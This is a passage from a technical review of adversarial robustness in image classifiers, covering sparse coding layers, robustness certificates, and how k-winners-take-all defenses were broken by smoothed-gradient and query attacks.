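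The argument is also about the direction of the attacker's changes and establishes little about their size. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they believe that bent surfaces force the attacker to make larger changes. They expect the effect to weaken with deeper classifiers and more complicated data, because an attack on a whole network rarely needs to maximize one particular unit. An l-infinity attack that uses only the gradient's sign also doesn't generally move perpendicular to the surface.

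### Attacks on digits and grayscale photographs

Paiton and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of fully connected classifiers. In each pair, one network had an LCA first layer whose dictionary was learned without labels, followed by a classifier trained on that layer's output. The control used leaky ReLUs, which let a small fraction of negative input through, and learned all its weights from labels. Both networks had the same number of trainable weights. The images were MNIST digits and a reduced version of CIFAR-10 that was converted to grayscale and cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy on clean images.

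| Dataset (2020) | Layers | First-layer units | With LCA | Without LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76% | 98.04% |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58% | 98.10% |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60% | 98.16% |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,568 | 56% | 61% |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | 2 | 3,136 | 59% | 62% |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1,568 | 68% | 71% |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3,136 | 69% | 70% |

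On CIFAR-10, the LCA networks lost one to five percentage points of clean accuracy, and all eight networks were far less accurate than convolutional networks.

The attack chose a random wrong label for each of the 10,000 test images and followed the sign of the loss gradient toward that label in steps of 0.005. It could change pixels by any amount within their valid range. It stopped when the network assigned that label 90% confidence, or after 500 steps. The measure of robustness was the mean squared difference between the original and attacked images.

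The attack reached 90% confidence on every network, usually well before the limit. In all but one comparison, it had to change the image more when the network had an LCA layer. The advantage was smaller on the photographs and with deeper classifiers, as Paiton and colleagues had expected. On MNIST, the attacked digits often resembled the target class. In one example, an attacked 1 that the network classified as a 3 also looked like a 3. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had no recognizable connection to the target class.

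The attack appears to have followed the gradient through the recurrence, because its update uses the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, which has to pass through the LCA layer. Paiton and colleagues worried that the recurrence might obscure gradients, so they monitored the gradient values by hand for every model and attack. However, they don't specify how the gradient passed through the inference steps, and monitoring its values would reveal a vanished gradient more readily than a misleading one.

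They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation, on one pair of MNIST networks, with much the same result. But they compared the perturbations at the moment each network first reached 90% confidence, and these may be larger than the smallest ones the attack could eventually find.

The 90% criterion depends on the scale of the logits. In the earlier linear classifier, the score is 0.3 and the boundary is 0.4 away. To reach 90% confidence in the wrong class, the score has to fall to about −2.2, which takes a perturbation of about 3.3. Halving the weights and the score leaves the boundary where it was but raises the required perturbation to about 6.3, so a less confident network would look more robust by this criterion.

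To address this problem, Paiton and colleagues divided each network's logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matched accuracy about equally well for both networks in a pair. This removes the most obvious distortion, but it only equalizes confidence on clean images, and the two networks' confidence may still grow at different rates once an attack has crossed the boundary. They did not measure the distance to the boundary or report robust accuracy for a fixed budget. They showed that a gradient attack needed larger changes to produce a confident error in a random class. This could be true even if the nearest boundary had not moved.

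The two networks differ in whether the first layer learned from labels as well as in whether its units compete, so the control does not isolate the effect of competition. A layer trained to reconstruct digits learns strokes and parts of digits as features, and perturbations built from strokes would probably look more meaningful with or without inhibition. Thresholding the same dictionary without lateral connections, as in the (0.9, 0.5) code, would have separated the two effects.

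### Codes that overreact to small distortions

*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Seung, 2022) measured how much a sparse code changes when the image changes. The dictionary had 784 elements and came from 50,000 MNIST digits. Seung computed the codes with a different algorithm that minimizes the same energy, running about 200,000 updates to make sure they converged. The coefficients could be negative.

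Sensitivity here means the length of the change in the code divided by the length of a very small change in the image. Seung compared random noise, a step toward a different image, and a slight elastic warp of the digit that leaves its class unchanged. The codes were most sensitive to warps, less sensitive to steps toward another image, and least sensitive to noise. They were more sensitive to warps than to steps toward another image for every λ from 0.03 to 3. In an ordinary ReLU network trained on labels, the hidden layer was less sensitive to warps than to steps toward another image, which is what a digit classifier needs.

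The cause is the same slope that appears in the two-element example. If D₊ contains the active elements and s₊ the signs of their coefficients, the active coefficients are

$$r_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1}\,(D_+^\top x - \lambda s_+)$$

where x is the image. As long as no unit switches on or off, the code is a linear function of the image, and inverting the overlap matrix makes it steep in some directions. For two active elements with overlap o, adding a little of one and subtracting the same amount of the other changes the code by 1/√(1 − o) times the length of the image change. At an overlap of 0.6 this gain is about 1.6.

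Larger groups of elements can cancel much more thoroughly than pairs. The first MNIST digit in Seung's analysis had 122 active elements, and no two of them overlapped by more than about 0.6. Yet one combination of them nearly canceled out, and the code's gain in that direction was 6.33. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to produce the same gain. The warps lined up with such high-gain directions more than the other changes did.

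Noise spreads evenly over all directions, so with 122 active elements in a space of 784 dimensions, about 84% of its power falls where the gain is zero. This explains why a sparse code tolerates noise well. But an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction with a gain of 6.33. For this digit, that direction looked like a noisy image with fine detail rather than a stroke.

Seung's classification tests agree with the sensitivity measurements. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each digit the label of the most similar training example, did worse on the sparse codes than on raw pixels, regardless of the number of labeled examples. With many labels, a linear classifier did better on the codes than on pixels, but it did equally well on the output of a network with random weights. With few labels, it did worse on the codes than on either the pixels or the random network's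 output.

This doesn't contradict Paiton and colleagues' results outright. Seung points out that they claimed robustness for a classifier's output, whereas the sensitivity is in the code, and that a linear classifier trained on enough examples can learn to give the steep directions little weight. Seung also suggests that adversarial perturbations of the ordinary network resemble noise, which sparse codes suppress. That would explain why perturbations made for an ordinary network fail against the LCA network, but not why Paiton and colleagues needed larger changes to attack the LCA network itself.

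The 2022 results show that an LCA layer can't be relied on to shrink perturbations before they reach the classifier, but Seung didn't run an adversarial attack, so whether sparse coding classifiers are fragile remains untested there. Any protection has to come from the gap before new units switch on, or from classifier weights that avoid the steep directions.

An evaluator can also use the formula to compute the exact derivative of a settled code from the active elements alone, so an attack doesn't have to backpropagate through hundreds of recurrent updates. Anyone repeating Paiton and colleagues' experiment could compare this derivative with the gradient their attack used.

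One remedy Seung mentions is to train the dictionary so that its elements overlap less, although this may work less well for large dictionaries. It would also weaken the competition, since elements at right angles don't inhibit one another. With no overlap, the two-element network gives the same code as thresholding alone. Its gap is then 0.1 and its slope 1, so it would be harder to disturb and less sensitive once disturbed, but it would lose the outward bend that Paiton and colleagues regard as protective.

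### Sparseness without competition

If a few strong responses are what protects a network, the lateral connections may not be needed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, varied a related property in ordinary residual networks with no added inhibition. They scored each unit by its class selectivity,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

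where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favorite class and μ_−max its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added the average score, multiplied by a factor α, to the training objective. A positive α made the units more selective, and a negative one made them less so.

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. More selective networks generally kept more accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks, although the order was less consistent for the most selective CIFAR-10 networks, which had already lost much of their clean accuracy. Less selective networks did better on common corruptions such as noise and blur. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, an 18-layer network averaged 17% accuracy when training discouraged selectivity and 13.5% when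 training neither discouraged nor encouraged it. Leavitt and Morcos also found that training on PGD examples made units more selective.

However, the PGD attack was weak for its stated budget of 16/255, because each step moved a pixel by at most 0.0001. With 40 steps, the number Leavitt and Morcos give for a related analysis, no pixel could move by more than 0.004, or about 1/255. Reaching the edge of the budget would have taken more than 600 steps. The results are therefore better evidence about robustness to very small perturbations than to perturbations of 16/255.

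To check for gradient masking, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial examples on networks trained without the selectivity term and tested them on networks trained with it. The more selective networks still resisted strong perturbations better, and Leavitt and Morcos cautiously conclude that masking doesn't fully explain the gain. But adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, and the strongly selective networks were trained toward a quite different objective. A direct attack with a larger step size would have been more informative.

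Their other evidence is that selective networks had a smaller input-output Jacobian. But the Jacobian can shrink without any change in the distance to the decision boundary, as it did in the linear classifier with rescaled scores.

Class selectivity is also only loosely related to the sparseness of an LCA code. A unit that detects a vertical stroke may be silent for most images but still respond to 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, so it is sparse but not very selective for any class. The study is some evidence that concentrated responses help against tiny perturbations even without competition between units, but it can't show how much of the LCA networks' advantage comes from sparseness.

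Competition can also occur without sparseness. Paiton and colleagues compare their network with a 2018 defense by Schott and colleagues, which reconstructs an MNIST digit with a separate generative model for each class. Both methods search for the coefficients that best reconstruct the image, and in both the coefficients interact during the search, but the 2018 defense uses a squared penalty, so none of its coefficients are exactly zero. Paiton and colleagues describe its robustness on MNIST as provable and suggest that their geometric argument might explain it. If so, the threshold would not be essential for robustness. However, Schott and colleagues' generative models are deep and nonlinear. With a linear dictionary and unrestricted coefficients, a squared penalty would reduce the competition to an ordinary linear layer.

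Weights can also be sparse. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared classifiers that take their input from ordinary principal components analysis with classifiers that use a sparse version, in which each component draws on only some of the pixels. They report that the sparse version was more robust. The reason is probably the same as for the heavy-tailed weights of the saturating networks, since concentrated weights have a smaller l1 norm than spread-out weights of the same length, which limits the effect of an l-infinity perturbation. A component of unit length has an l1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels and 7 if it is spread evenly over 49. The attacker's influence on the component therefore falls by a factor of four, and the margin grows if the signal separating the classes falls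 by less than that.

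## Guarantees for sparse codes under perturbation

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a given radius can change the predicted class, so it doesn't depend on how good any attack is at finding perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, a 2020 paper by Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, gives such a proof for a linear classifier applied to a sparse code.

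### The certificate

The code a(x) of an image x minimizes the same energy as before, the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity. Coefficients may be negative, and every dictionary element Φ_i has unit length. Each class j has a weight vector W_j, and its logit is W_j·a(x).

The encoder gap measures how far the inactive elements are from becoming active. Each element has a slack of λ − |Φ_i·(x − Φa(x))|, where x − Φa(x) is the residual. The slack is zero for active elements and never negative. For any chosen s, the encoder gap τ_s(x) is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack, so all but s of the elements have a slack of at least τ_s(x).

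The restricted isometry constant η_s measures how nearly a group of s elements can cancel out. It is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\eta_s)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\Phi z\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\eta_s)\,\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every code z with at most s nonzero coefficients. If elements are at right angles to one another, η_s is 0. If some combination of s elements cancels completely, η_s is at least 1, and the theorem no longer applies.

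Now let an attacker add a perturbation v with an l2 length of at most ν. If τ_s(x) > 2ν, the code is stable:

$$\|a(x+v)-a(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}$$

Let ρ be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and c_W the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The predicted class cannot change as long as

$$\nu \;\le\; \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\; \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}$$

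All of these quantities can be computed from the clean image, the dictionary and the weights. This requires no attack or input gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

### Why it holds

The proof has four steps.

1. The reconstruction moves no further than the image does. Each code minimizes its own energy, so a small step from one code toward the other can't lower that energy. Adding the conditions for the clean and the perturbed code gives ‖p‖² ≤ p·v, where p is the change in the reconstruction, and so ‖p‖ ≤ ν.
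2. The residual is the image minus the reconstruction, so it changes by at most ν + ν = 2ν. Its overlap with any unit-length element changes by no more than that, and an element whose slack exceeds 2ν stays silent.
3. Both codes therefore draw on the same s elements, and so does their difference. The restricted isometry property then converts the bound on the reconstruction into a bound on the code, since √(1 − η_s) times the change in the code is at most ‖p‖.
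4. A change in the code reduces the lead over a rival class by at most c_W times its length. The prediction survives while that is less than ρ.

The second step can be tightened. The residual changes by v − p, and because ‖p‖² ≤ p·v, we have ‖v − p‖² ≤ ‖v‖² − p·v ≤ ‖v‖². The residual therefore changes by at most ν, so a gap larger than ν is enough.

### The bound on two elements

In the two-element example, the elements overlap by 0.6 and λ is 0.1. An image equal to the first element has the code (0.9, 0) and an encoder gap of 0.04. If the classifier picks the larger response, ρ is 0.9 and c_W is √2.

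With s = 1, a single element has no other element to cancel with, so η₁ is 0. The margin would allow a radius of 0.64, but the gap limits it to 0.02. The second unit switches on at a perturbation of length 0.05, but the class does not change until 0.45. The certificate cannot extend past 0.05 because the proof for s = 1 assumes that the second unit stays inactive. Once that unit is active, the code can respond about 1.6 times as strongly to a change in the image, and the bound for s = 1 no longer applies.

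With s = 2, no element has to stay inactive, so the gap condition no longer applies. However, the constant is worse, at η₂ = 0.6, and the radius becomes 0.9 × √0.4 / √2, or 0.40.

| Overlap between the elements | Certified radius, s = 1 | Certified radius, s = 2 | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

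Overlap shrinks the gap and raises η₂. It also moves the boundary closer, because similar elements are harder to tell apart. Competition does not change the distances in the last column. The certificate proves that a classifier is robust up to some radius, but not that sparse coding made it more robust.

Setting s to the size of the dictionary works here because two elements in general position are linearly independent. A dictionary with more elements than pixels is linearly dependent, so s must be small enough that every set of s elements is still independent. Some elements must then be inactive, and since no slack exceeds λ, the certified radius can't exceed λ/2.

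### Mutual coherence

For a given dictionary, computing η_s exactly is generally intractable. Sulam and colleagues replace it with measures of overlap that are easy to compute. The mutual coherence μ is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two elements. The Babel function μ_(s−1) is the largest total overlap between one element and any s − 1 others. They satisfy

$$\eta_s \;\le\; \mu_{(s-1)} \;\le\; (s-1)\,\mu$$

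so putting the Babel function in place of η_s gives a valid, if smaller, radius.

How restrictive this is depends on the dictionary. Sulam and colleagues used a synthetic dictionary of 120 elements in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054, so the simple bound (s − 1)μ stays below 1 up to s = 19. Seung's MNIST dictionary had overlaps of about 0.6, so the bound exceeds 1 when s is above 2, and the digit Seung analyzed had 122 active elements. Even with the exact value of η₁₂₂, the margin condition would allow at most 16% of the radius it allows for orthogonal elements, because the code's gain of 6.33 for those 122 elements means that √(1 − η₁₂₂) is at most 1/6.33, or about 0.16.

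Earlier stability results assumed that the data were sparse combinations of the dictionary's elements. For example, if a signal has k active elements and k < (1 + 1/μ)/3, where μ is the dictionary's coherence, a suitable λ guarantees a positive encoder gap. When μ is 0.6, this bound is below 1, so it does not allow even one active element. The encoder gap, which Mehta and Gray introduced in 2013, avoids the assumption because it can be measured on the images at hand.

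### Certified accuracy on synthetic signals and digits

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate covers that radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Sulam and colleagues first tested the certificate on synthetic signals of unit length, labeled by a random linear classifier on their codes. They discarded signals with a margin below 0.05, so clean accuracy was 100%. PGD attacks with l2 budgets below the smallest certified radius changed no labels, as the theorem guarantees, and accuracy began to fall only at larger budgets. They describe the bound as somewhat loose.

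On MNIST, dictionaries of 256 elements were trained together with the classifier at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3. On 200 test images, the classifier's certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most frequent answer, and derives a certified radius from how often that answer occurs. With only 200 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two points, so the comparison could not have detected a small difference.

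The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation. Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, but it needs many classifications per image, has a small probability of certifying wrongly (0.01% in this test), and needs a different smoothed model for each noise level.

The larger λ allowed larger certified radii but made the code less expressive. Sulam and colleagues ran PGD only on the synthetic signals, so for the digits they have a lower bound on robust accuracy but no upper bound from an attack. It is therefore unclear how much the certificate underestimates robustness on the digits.

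Training also weakens competition between the dictionary elements. The loss included the penalty α‖I − ΦᵀΦ‖², which pushes the elements toward being orthogonal, and all 256 can be orthogonal because MNIST images have 784 pixels. The certificate therefore improves as lateral inhibition disappears.

A separate theorem in the paper bounds how much worse robust performance can be on new images than on the training images, provided the gap exceeds 2ν on every training image. The attacker's budget adds only a small term, inversely proportional to the number of training images m. The main term is of order √((d + 1)p/m) for d pixels and p dictionary elements. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and this dictionary, the main term, including the theorem's logarithm, is more than six times the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for this model.

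### Are the gaps large enough for the usual budgets?

The theory assumes images with an l2 length of at most 1. A uniformly mid-gray CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an l2 budget of 0.25 is about 0.9% of its length. After the image is rescaled to length 1, the theorem needs a gap of about 0.018. The largest perturbation allowed by an l-infinity budget of 8/255 has a length of 1.74, or 6.3% of the image's, and needs a gap of about 0.126. If λ is 0.2, this larger gap would require all but s elements to have an overlap with the residual below 0.074.

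Sulam and colleagues show that positive gaps exist for CIFAR-10 images as well as digits and that they grow with s and λ, but they certify accuracy only on MNIST. A sufficient gap at 0.25 seems plausible for photographs, but the same s must also give a tolerable η_s, which looks harder. If a dictionary had a gain of 6.33, as in Seung's digit, certifying a perturbation of 6.3% would require a ratio ρ/c_W of at least 0.40. That ratio is 0.64 in the two-element example, where the image is a perfect copy of one element.

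The certificate does not cover the large l-infinity budgets common on MNIST, whatever the gaps are. A budget of 0.25 on 784 pixels allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 7. At λ = 0.3, the certified radius is at most 0.15 on the theory's scale, which is at most about 4.2 in pixel units because no digit image has an l2 norm above 28.

### When the recurrence stops early

The theorem describes the exact minimizer of the energy. Sulam and colleagues trained with 25 iterations of a fast sparse coding algorithm. At deployment, however, they used the algorithm only to find the active elements, then solved for their coefficients exactly.

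A recurrent layer that stops before it settles can return a code that differs from the exact one, and a unit that the proof assumes is silent may be active in it. A certificate is still possible if the stopped code provably lies within a distance e of the exact code for the clean image and for every perturbed image within the budget. The stopped code then changes by at most ν/√(1 − η_s) + 2e, and the margin must exceed c_W times that bound. Measuring e only on clean images is not enough, because an attacker could look for images on which the network settles slowly.

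### A deep classifier after the code

The bound on the code doesn't depend on the classifier that follows, but the certificate does. If that classifier is a deep network, c_W must be replaced by L, a bound on how fast the margin over any rival class can change with the code. L is usually computed by multiplying the norms of all the layers' weight matrices, so two extra layers whose matrices each have norm 3 would divide the margin part of the radius by nine.

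Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, reduce this loss by applying the idea of the encoder gap to every layer. Their property, sparse local Lipschitzness, holds at an input if, within some radius r, a chosen set of output units stays inactive and the output changes by at most l times the change in the input. For a ReLU unit with weights w and bias b, the distance to activation is |w·t + b|/‖w‖, where t is the layer's input. Removing the rows and columns of the weight matrix that belong to inactive units leaves a smaller matrix, whose norm serves as l.

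For stacked layers, the values of l multiply, and each layer's radius is divided by the product of the earlier layers' l. For example, if a silent unit's summed input is −0.2 and its weight vector has length 2, its input must change by at least 0.1 to activate it. If the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation by up to 1.6 times, the image must change by at least 0.0625. The certified radius is the smaller of the overall r and M/(2‖A‖l), where M is the margin and A is the matrix of the final linear classifier.

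Declaring more units silent lowers l but also shrinks r, because the silent set then includes units closer to their thresholds. Muthukumar and Sulam find the best trade-off for each image by binary search over the radius. They report that counting only the units that can be active lowers the Lipschitz bound two- to threefold in typical settings. The 2020 theorem is a special case of theirs, and their composition rule could in principle cover a sparse code followed by ReLU layers.

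This kind of certificate also applies to ordinary ReLU networks, which have silent units and gaps without any competition. In one two-layer MNIST network, at most half the units in each layer were active for any test image. The certificate is therefore evidence for a sparse coding layer only if its radius is larger than that of a comparable network without one.

### Deep pursuit

A designer can make every layer a sparse coding layer instead of adding ordinary layers after a sparse code. A ReLU layer with a bias of −λ already performs the thresholding step, so a feed-forward network amounts to a stack of sparse coding problems, each solved very roughly. In 2019 Romano and colleagues proposed layered basis pursuit, which solves these problems properly, one layer at a time, with each layer reconstructing the code of the layer below. Its errors accumulate with depth, and there is no clear way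 to add skip connections.

Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2021), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, proposed deep pursuit, which solves for all the layers together:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_l \,\ge\, 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \|w_{j-1} - B_j w_j\|_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{l}\lambda_j \|w_j\|_1$$

Here w_0 is the image, w_j is the activity of layer j and B_j is its dictionary. The sum favors activity in each layer that reconstructs the layer below and is easy for the layer above to reconstruct, so activity flows in both directions on every iteration.

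The whole network then has one large dictionary with the B_j on its diagonal and negative identity matrices just below them. Its mutual coherence can be lower than that of the separate layers. For example, two unit-length columns of B_1 with an inner product of 0.6 each gain an entry of −1 in a different row, so their lengths grow to √2 and their normalized inner product falls to 0.3. Skip connections add more blocks, which lowers the smallest coherence the dictionary can have.

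Cazenavette and colleagues trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM under an l-infinity budget, backpropagating through all the iterations. The models in their main comparison all had about 90% clean accuracy. They plot robust accuracy over several budgets. After very few iterations, deep pursuit with skip connections resisted the attack better than layered basis pursuit. Without skip connections, deep pursuit needed more iterations to match layered basis pursuit.

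That comparison used their shallowest design, which has six convolutional layers according to the appendix of the 2020 preprint, so it hardly tests the claim that deep pursuit avoids the errors that accumulate in deep networks. The preprint also reports that skip connections generally helped feed-forward networks, but at two of the greater depths the wider networks resisted FGSM better without them. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual versions reached zero training loss very quickly and so stopped changing during the phase when robustness usually improved.

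The certificate doesn't transfer to these networks. They run for a fixed number of iterations with learned step sizes, and the reconstruction error rose over the last few iterations, so the final activity isn't the minimizer that the proof requires. Lower coherence did accompany higher robustness, but both changed with the number of iterations, so it's hard to say whether coherence was the cause.

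FGSM is also a weak test for iterative networks. Most of their improvement against FGSM came after training accuracy had leveled off, while the feed-forward network became less robust over the same period. A growing margin would explain this, but so would a flatter or more sharply curved loss surface around the images. Cazenavette and colleagues did not run PGD, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

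## Winner-take-all and other hard selection

Hard selection keeps a fixed number of the largest activations at full value and sets the rest to zero, so a unit that enters this group jumps from zero to its full activation. In an LCA layer, by contrast, a unit whose state exceeds the threshold λ outputs the difference between the two, so its output rises gradually from zero.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in an image classifier with such a rule. For a layer with N outputs y, their k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) is

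$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a convolutional network, all channels at all positions compete in one pool. The number of winners k is a fixed fraction γ of the pool, 10% or 20% in the main experiments.

### Why the output jumps

Suppose a layer has two units with outputs 1 and 0.98 and passes on only the larger output. A unit in the next layer gives the two outputs weights of 2 and −3, so its input is 2. If an attacker raises the second output by 0.03, the second unit wins and the input becomes −3.03. With ReLUs, which would pass on both outputs, the same change would move the input only from −0.94 to −1.03.

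One unit replaces another among the winners when their activations are equal, so the output jumps by that shared activation times the difference between their outgoing weights, here about 1 × 5. With fewer winners, these swaps happen at higher activations, which makes the jumps larger.

Between jumps the network is linear, so its gradient is correct for the piece containing the image but gives no information about the next piece. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer with random weights, any input change that is large enough relative to the input, and not just a rescaling of it, almost certainly changes the set of winners. The required size shrinks as the layer widens and grows as γ falls. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate the distance between jumps in a real network, but it explains a trade-off in their experiments. Lowering γ makes jumps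 larger but rarer, and robust accuracy under PGD peaked around γ = 0.1.

The output is also discontinuous in the weights, which could have ruined training. Xiao and colleagues argue that jumps are rare during training because, in a wide layer, different images have nearly separate sets of winners. A weight update then changes few of these sets, and the loss summed over many images stays fairly smooth. Training did converge slowly when γ was below 0.2, so they started with more winners and reduced the number in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

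Xiao and colleagues masked the gradient on purpose. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Attackers usually get around gradient masking by substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but Xiao and colleagues expected this to fail against k-WTA. They knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA, and thought that approximating it at every layer would accumulate too much error.

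The test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). In the table, 10% of the units win.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (2019) | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Transfer from a VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.9% |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 71.0% |
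| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 51.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

A fifth attack, a version of PGD with momentum, reduced the accuracy of the two k-WTA networks to 13.1% and 50.7%, which Xiao and colleagues claimed as the networks' robustness. The table gives reason to be cautious about these figures, because the three white-box attacks agree to within about three points on the adversarially trained ReLU network but differ by 19 points on its k-WTA counterpart. This suggests that an attack's success depended on how well it handled the jumps.

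### Averaging over noisy copies

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the released k-WTA defense in 2020, with 10% of units active and a budget of 8/255. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated throughout, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They traced this to abrupt jumps in the margin between the top two logits. When plotted along a random direction, the margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input.

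They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 copies with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 8/255 per pixel value), and took 100 steps along such estimates. Accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network, and from what they give as the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The attack works because averaging replaces the loss L with a smoothed version of it:

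$$\tilde L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L(x+\delta)\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Jumps much closer together than σ largely cancel in this average, and the broad trend of the loss survives. The smoothed loss has a gradient everywhere, even if L does not:

$$\nabla \tilde L(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\big(L(x+\delta) - L(x-\delta)\big)\,\delta\right]$$

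An attacker can estimate the right-hand side from the loss values alone. For example, suppose a one-dimensional loss is flat except that it jumps up by 0.1 at every multiple of 0.1. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, but its overall slope is 1. An attacker at 0.05 who compares the losses 0.04 to either side finds no difference. The losses 0.33 to either side differ by 0.6 over a distance of 0.66, which gives a slope of 0.91.

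In the staircase example, averaging the ordinary gradients at any number of noisy points would give zero, because each gradient is zero. Averaging gradients gives the same answer as averaging loss differences if the loss has no jumps, but otherwise it leaves the jumps out. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences, but the formula in their paper adds the gradients at x + δ and x − δ, so it is unclear which average produced their result.

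The estimate needs many copies because, with loss differences, each mirrored pair of points measures the slope in only one random direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. On a perfectly even slope, the estimated direction would have a cosine similarity to the true one of about 0.87 with 10,000 pairs and about 0.11 with 40. Using 10,000 pairs for 100 steps takes two million evaluations of the network per image.

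*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) turned smoothing into a general add-on for gradient attacks by averaging the gradients at random points around the current image. Against a k-WTA ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding smoothing lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 33.1% with 10 PGD steps and from 48.2% to 30.7% with 100. Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy much further. If they used loss differences, one reason may be that averaged gradients miss the jumps in the loss. The two groups may also have attacked differently trained networks.

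### What a standard test finds

Croce and Hein tested a k-WTA network with AutoAttack in 2020. The network had 79.3% clean accuracy, and its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The table compares it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, at budgets of 0.031 and 8/255.

| Attack (2020) | k-WTA network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 87.1% |
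| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted, rescaled logit difference | 32.3% | 44.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% | 44.8% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 20.4% | 53.1% |
| All four together | 18.5% | 44.0% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks nearly agree and the gradient-free one, Square Attack, is the weakest, as expected when gradients are informative. On the k-WTA network, Square Attack is the strongest and causes most of the drop in accuracy, while FAB, which relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, finds no adversarial examples. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) give the general reason in *Beware the Black-Box*, a black-box study of nine defenses that included k-WTA. Gradient masking can stop an attack that needs gradients without stopping one that doesn't.

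Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA against black-box attacks only with adversarial examples transferred from other networks, and concluded that white-box attacks were stronger. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples often transfer badly, because even two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally. A query attack on the network itself would have exposed the problem.

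*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) identifies a more mundane fault in the original evaluation. The PGD attack returned the last point of its search and discarded any adversarial examples found on the way. This matters little with a smooth loss, because the last point usually has close to the highest loss. With a loss that jumps up and down at every step, the attack may pass through a misclassified image and finish on a correctly classified one. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* now uses k-WTA as its example of a defense that hides adversarial examples without removing them.

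An attack designed for the defense reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero. AutoAttack alone left it at 18.5%, which would have suggested a modest gain over an undefended network.

### How the layer undid adversarial training

After adversarial training, the ReLU network in Xiao and colleagues' table kept at least 43.6% accuracy, while the k-WTA network kept 0.16% under the smoothed attack. Adding the k-WTA layer therefore made the network far less robust.

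Adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack it trains against. If the loss jumps whenever the input changes by a fraction of a brightness level, PGD returns nearly arbitrary perturbations, and the network learns to tolerate those. The worst perturbations in the budget never appear in training, so nothing pushes the decision boundary away from them. The training loss still falls, and accuracy under the same kind of PGD is still about 50%.

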